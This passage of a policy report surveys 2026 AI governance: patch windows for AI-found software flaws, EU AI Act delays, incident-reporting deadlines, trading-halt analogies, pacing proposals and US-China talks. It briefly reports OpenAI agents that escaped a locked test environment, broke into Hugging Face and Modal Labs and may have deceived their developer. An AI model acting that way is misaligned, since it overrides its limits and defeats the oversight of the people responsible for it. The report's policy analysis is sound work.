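| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 10% | 18% | 26% | 34% |

In a short window, the defenders' speed matters much more than the attackers'. Suppose attackers need only five and a half months on average, the middle of the AI Security Institute's latest range for open-weight models. With a three-month window, the chance of finishing in time falls from 57 to 51 percent for defenders who take three months, and from 20 to 17 percent for those who take a year.

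The open-source figures suggest that many defenders are slow. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches made by November fixed flaws from that group, only 39 percent of the group had a patch after more than five months, which implies an average wait of about 11 months. The wait for real flaws may be shorter, because some reports were wrong and will never lead to a patch. But some patches probably fixed flaws reported after May, which would make the wait longer, and users still have to install the patches.

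Slow defenders may do even worse than the table suggests, because the formula counts some of them as finishing on the first day. If a hospital needs at least four months to test and install a fix, a three-month window gives it no head start. Commey would therefore end a window when milestones are met, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of after the fixed waits now proposed in legislation. But waiting for the slowest defenders could take years, and by then many attackers would have found a substitute. A late fix is still worth installing, because it stops the attacks that follow.

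### Organisations outside the window

In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, through its Glasswing programme, mainly to organisations that write or maintain software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the programme as limited to a few major technology companies. Schools and hospitals buy most of their software, so they benefit when a supplier uses Glasswing to fix a flaw and they install the update, but not if they still run a system that the supplier no longer updates. Early access would not have protected most British victims of the autumn 2026 attacks, which exploited weaknesses that security experts already knew about.

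In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but not enough. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to check AI-discovered flaws and pass them on to government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The announcement did not say how quickly anyone was fixing the flaws.

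Anthropic has widened access since April. In October it merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security professionals and created three tiers of access, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. A school that gains access still needs staff to act on what the model finds.

Volunteer maintainers, by contrast, receive more findings than they can handle. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic will try to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports, and will include a possible patch when it has one. Slower reporting spares the volunteers but leaves known flaws unpatched for longer. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, and Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them to maintainers. Some of the other 4,100 or so are duplicates, but an attacker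 with a similar model could find the rest.

Paying for maintainers' time may therefore do more good than a longer window. By Commey's formula, defenders who take a year have a 20 percent chance of a head start in a three-month window. Making the window four times as long raises that to 44 percent, while helping them work four times as fast raises it to 57 percent without delaying the public release.

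## Which rules can act fast on harms without slowing the benefits?

The volunteers who maintain software can't keep up with the flaws that AI finds, and legislators have a similar problem. A parliament may need years to write a law about a new tool that an attacker may be able to use within hours. Lawmakers can respond quickly to a sudden harm only if they have already passed a rule that covers it or given an official the power to step in.

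### Five years from ChatGPT

*Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (Kim, 2026) counts 610 days between OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT and the EU AI Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024. The full process was longer, because the European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and most of its duties were due to begin only in August 2026.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that this law further postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The first of these duties will begin just over five years after ChatGPT's launch. The delay spared firms some confusion, because the technical standards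 they needed to comply were not ready. But it also left people unprotected for another 16 months against tools that fail unnoticed, as the sepsis predictor did.

The same amendment dealt with one fast harm much sooner, by banning "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission (2026) announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, just over eleven months after Grok's image feature caused an outcry. Lawmakers could move quickly because a bill was already going through the legislature, the harm was obvious, and hardly anyone could claim to lose a benefit. Yet people had made millions of images with Grok within days, so even this unusually quick law came too late for the first victims.

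Kim models such delays with two S-shaped curves, one for the spread of the technology and one for the spread of the rules, and treats the gap between them as the burden on society. The rules reach half of their full coverage at

midpoint = start date + rollout time ÷ 2

Starting a year earlier therefore moves the midpoint twice as far as finishing the rollout a year sooner. In the simulation, an earlier start cut the burden by 64 percent and a shorter rollout cut it by 30 percent. Kim offers these figures as illustrations. The model also counts every use of AI that no rule covers as a burden, including the useful ones, so it can't show whether a rule is worth having. But it gives a rough measure of the Omnibus, which moved the midpoint back by eight months when it stretched the rollout of the first high-risk duties from two years to three years and four months.

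Congress has been slower than Brussels. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Voluntary deals and executive action move faster. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and on 29 September the leading companies signed an accord at the White House promising to police themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) points out that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. The White House's SI Force (the administration calls AI "super intelligence") has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The next administration can drop such arrangements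 just as quickly.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Governments can't respond to harms they don't know about. Several rules now require AI developers to report serious incidents, and the deadlines vary considerably.

| Rule | Deadline after discovery | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Has little to apply to until the high-risk rules begin in December 2027 |
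| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | In use by the companies that signed it |
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, otherwise 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
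| Anthropic's proposal for a federal law | 15 days for serious security incidents | Proposal only |

The last row comes from *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder. Under the same proposal, developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months.

None of these deadlines would stop an attack in progress. The intruder in the Argentine healthcare case, for example, needed only 90 minutes. But a report can warn the next victim. Such warnings would have had some value in autumn 2026, because attackers had been using ARTEX for about three months before the British authorities publicly described the rise in attacks.

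But the rules in the table would probably have missed ARTEX, since they bind the developers of AI models and not people who build attack tools on top of those models. For misuse, reports from victims are more informative. Japan's figures are good because any company that suffers a breach has to report it within days. A 2022 EU directive on cybersecurity goes further and requires hospitals, power companies and other essential organisations to send a first warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident.

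Reports from developers are most useful when a model does something its makers did not intend. For these reports, the definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. SB 53 counts loss of control of a model as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in unless regulators decided that the agents had deceived the company in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. In a September letter to Senate leaders, members of a coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that AI companies had not been fully open about such incidents with unreleased models (ARI, 2026). They want independent audits to be compulsory, because voluntary disclosure lets companies decide what to reveal.

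Reporting rules delay almost no benefits. Their main weakness is that people hide mistakes when they fear punishment. American aviation has partly solved this with a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976, under which pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Harms such as loneliness or lost skills have no moment of discovery from which to set a reporting deadline, so they have to be measured regularly instead.

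### What stock exchanges learned about stopping

Stock exchanges have long experience of halting automated systems that go wrong. Regulators set up market-wide halts after the crash of 1987, but in the Flash Crash of 2010 prices did not fall quite far enough to trigger them. A much smaller automatic rule at the futures exchange did work. It paused trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds, and prices there began to recover straight afterwards, according to the joint report by the two American market regulators, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The pause did not cover individual shares, some of which went on trading at absurd prices, a few as low as a penny. The exchanges later cancelled the worst of these trades.

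Within weeks, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved five-minute trading pauses for any large company's stock whose price moved 10 percent in five minutes. It later replaced the pauses with price bands and lowered the threshold for the first market-wide trading halt to a 7 percent fall.

The new trading pauses did not prevent the losses at Knight Capital, a trading firm, because they were triggered by the price of each share, not by how much one firm was buying. On 1 August 2012, Knight installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, where an old function started running again. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the firm sent more than 4 million orders into the market and lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. Another SEC rule from 2010 already required brokers to put automatic limits on their own orders, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million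 in 2013 because its limits were inadequate. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 warning emails before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

The same two layers could apply to AI companies. Limits inside the company would cut off a swarm of agents that starts contacting outside computers, without waiting for a person to read an email. An outside authority could then suspend a model if its owner was slow to stop it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to make a company restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. In June, the American government used export controls, which were not designed for this purpose, to take two models offline for 18 days.

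Stock exchanges can tie a trading halt to a price that everyone can see, but AI has no equivalent. A regulator could agree with developers in advance on a substitute, such as confirmed attacks by a model on systems outside the company, but a badly chosen threshold can do harm. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts that were triggered when the market fell by 5 and 7 percent. They closed the market twice in the first four trading days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before the halt, and the authorities scrapped them the same week. Attackers who expected a model to be suspended might likewise rush to use it first.

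Suspending a model deprives every user of all its benefits while the suspension lasts, and exchanges keep most trading halts to minutes for the same reason. A suspension also works only on models running on a company's own servers. Officials can order websites to stop hosting a model's parameters, but people who have already downloaded the parameters can keep using them, as they did with ARTEX.

### Caps before release

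Caps take effect before harm occurs. Under a cap, a developer might release a model to a few users first, submit it to tests, or accept a limit on how fast the model's use or abilities may grow. Staged release suits harms that would show up in a small trial, and tests suit severe misuse that an examiner can look for, such as help with designing a virus. Economists have shown that a growth limit that adjusts to new evidence is a good choice for a regulator who doesn't know how developers learn.

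Caps delay more benefits than reporting rules do. How much more depends on what firms can do in the meantime. A 90-day hold on a model causes little delay if firms keep preparing with older ones. Narrower caps delay fewer benefits. For example, the nudification ban forbids one use and leaves the underlying image models on sale, and a limit on virology advice affects a few thousand scientists, whom a developer can vet.

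*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) divides caps on a whole model's development into three kinds. Input limits restrict resources such as computing power, safety gates stop a developer from continuing until it passes them, and speed limits restrict how much progress it can make at a time. Input limits are popular because computing power is easy to measure, but Leicht thinks companies could easily game them. He would combine all three in sequence.

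### Paying for harm, and paying for help

Courts act last, and almost two years passed between Sewell Setzer's death and the settlement with Character.AI and Google. Liability works well for harms that have an identifiable victim and a traceable cause, and it may discourage companies from releasing careless products long before any case reaches court. From 9 December 2026, a new EU product liability directive makes such cases easier to win by treating software as a product, covering medically recognised psychological harm, and letting judges presume that a product was defective when the technology is too complex for the victim to prove the defect.

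In his November essay, Amodei argued that liability should continue alongside regulation and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and adds that liability alone isn't enough because the incentives are misaligned.

Insurance can cover damage that would bankrupt a company, and it can also act before the harm, because insurers would rather prevent an accident than pay for it. In 1866, the year after the *Sultana* exploded, businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, founded a company that insured boilers and sent its own inspectors to check them. In 1957 Congress required nuclear reactor owners to buy private insurance. Under the current law, if an accident costs more than the owner's policy covers, all reactor owners share the excess, up to roughly $16 billion. AI developers could share costs in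 the same way, which would give each of them a reason to watch the others. So far the insurance market has moved away from covering AI, and in late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude it from ordinary business policies.

Governments can also speed up slow processes. In 2020 the American government paid companies to manufacture Covid vaccines while trials were still running, so doses were ready when regulators authorised them. A hospital could similarly connect its records to a new diagnostic tool, train its staff and try the tool on old scans while regulators were still testing it. The wait would then do far less harm, since it would delay only the final step. On defences against harms, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) annotates one frontier developer's June blueprint, which includes a government-wide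 resilience strategy for computing, biodefence and cybersecurity.

| Tool | Harms it suits | How fast it acts | Benefits it delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Break-ins, agents that escape control, deaths | 1 to 15 days after discovery, so it helps later victims | Almost none |
| Suspending a model | Sudden harm from a model on a company's servers | Seconds if automatic, days if officials decide | Every use of the model while the halt lasts |
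| Ban on one use | Known harms with no useful side, such as nudification | About a year to pass, then immediately | Almost none |
| Tests and staged release | Severe misuse that tests can find, faults that a small trial can show | Before the harm | Whatever only the new model can do, for weeks or months |
| Limits on AI-driven research | Loss of control as AI improves itself | Before the harm | Later models, by months |
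| Liability and insurance | Harms with a known victim and cause | Years for payment, sooner if insurers inspect | Risky products |
| Help with defence and adoption | Cyberattacks, failures in schools and hospitals | Days for a browser update, years for a hospital | None |

The tools that work without delaying AI's benefits much are mostly narrow or automatic. The tools that could prevent the worst harms delay the benefits more, and they caused most of the argument in 2026.

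### The pacing proposals of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of AI companies published on 28 July, had 1,324 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). They asked for a brake that could be used if necessary, but did not say when anyone should apply it.

The statement came a week after OpenAI revealed that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped a locked test environment and hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident made OpenAI pause its model training. Altman said afterwards that the industry might have to slow down to leave "enough time for society to harden".

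Amodei's November essay outlined a law based on the idea. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which companies would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

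The waiting period is an unusual control because the company could keep selling the model. Ordinary customers would lose nothing at first, though the benefits of later models would arrive some months late. Because the model would stay on sale, the wait would not stop a customer from using it to attack a hospital. It addresses only the danger that AI speeds up its own development until nobody can supervise it.

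Two groups have estimated how much a waiting period would delay AI progress, both with the AI Futures Project's model, so the estimates are not independent. Lifland finds that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. By contrast, Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also estimates that Anthropic's 14-day version would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

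The total delay is longer than the wait because the wait applies to one AI model after another. The ratio falls as the wait gets longer, from 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting for a 14-day wait to 2.1 for a 60-day wait. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Even a one-year delay would require a wait of more than about six months, if these estimates are right.

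Congress has three bills to choose from. According to a comparison by Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican |
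| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Standards | No binding federal ones | Approval needed before release | Government sets them, and can block release |
| Limits on pace | No | No | Yes, on the growth of capabilities or of inputs |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would begin only after 18 months. Starting with the halts is sensible because they need little preparation, while a testing regime needs staff and standards. But open-weight models are catching up so quickly that by the time the other measures begin, anyone could probably download a model better at hacking than any on sale when the bill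 passed. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January will lapse.

### Who gains from the rules?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the firms they are supposed to restrain. He argues that audits and evaluators are fixed costs. If they came to $5 million a year, a company with $1 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it on compliance, while one with $10 million would spend 50%. Sacks also says the plan can't work for the many small models that businesses customise for themselves.

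A size threshold addresses the first complaint. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue whose models took an enormous amount of computing to train. The second complaint is harder to address, because an exemption for small customised models would leave out the ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards, as VandeHei and Allen note. Regulators would need other measures for those models, such as bans on particular uses and help for defenders.

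Some evidence suggests that companies shape rules in their own interest by weakening them rather than by making them too strict. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thinks it might have made it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Amodei's November plan goes well beyond that draft. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can restrain itself at all, and observes that Amodei's worries did not delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei had compared the evaluators inside AI companies to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties.

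Lifland supports letting the government block models but prefers to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Deciding whether a model is safe enough involves judgement calls that the science of risk assessment can't yet settle, whereas officials can count computing power. Leicht thinks companies would game this input limit, and nobody has tried it on a large enough scale to show who is right.

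The companies and their critics also disagree about how much power states should keep to regulate AI. The June blueprint would write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and stop states from adding their own. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. This matters for fast harms because California had incident reporting in force before Congress had voted on anything, and a federal ceiling would restrict the legislatures that have acted first.

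### Rivals who don't slow down

Sacks also asked in September why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down, according to the headline of *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). They don't need it, and Anthropic has delayed a training run. But Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Each company might accept a longer delay if the others did too, but refuse to go first. A law solves that problem within one country.

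An American rule doesn't bind China. The slowdown that Lifland wants would last far longer than the American lead, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei expects more from domestic measures combined with controls on chip exports to China. In the modelling, a 60-day wait sets American developers back about four months. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, which is a rough guide to the size of the American lead. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, the wait would use up more than half of that lead and perhaps nearly all of it. They might slow down, though, because some of them train on the outputs of American models and would have less to copy.

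The American and Chinese governments have started to talk. In September they agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that the American Treasury Secretary also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but that this agreement appeared in no written statement.

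A hotline can stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union took a similar approach in 1972, when they agreed on rules to prevent collisions and provocations between their warships without limiting how many either could build. The agreement lasted because each navy could see whether the other was complying. Training runs can't be observed this way, so an agreement on the speed of AI development would need inspectors in data centres or a reliable way to track chips, and neither government has announced one.
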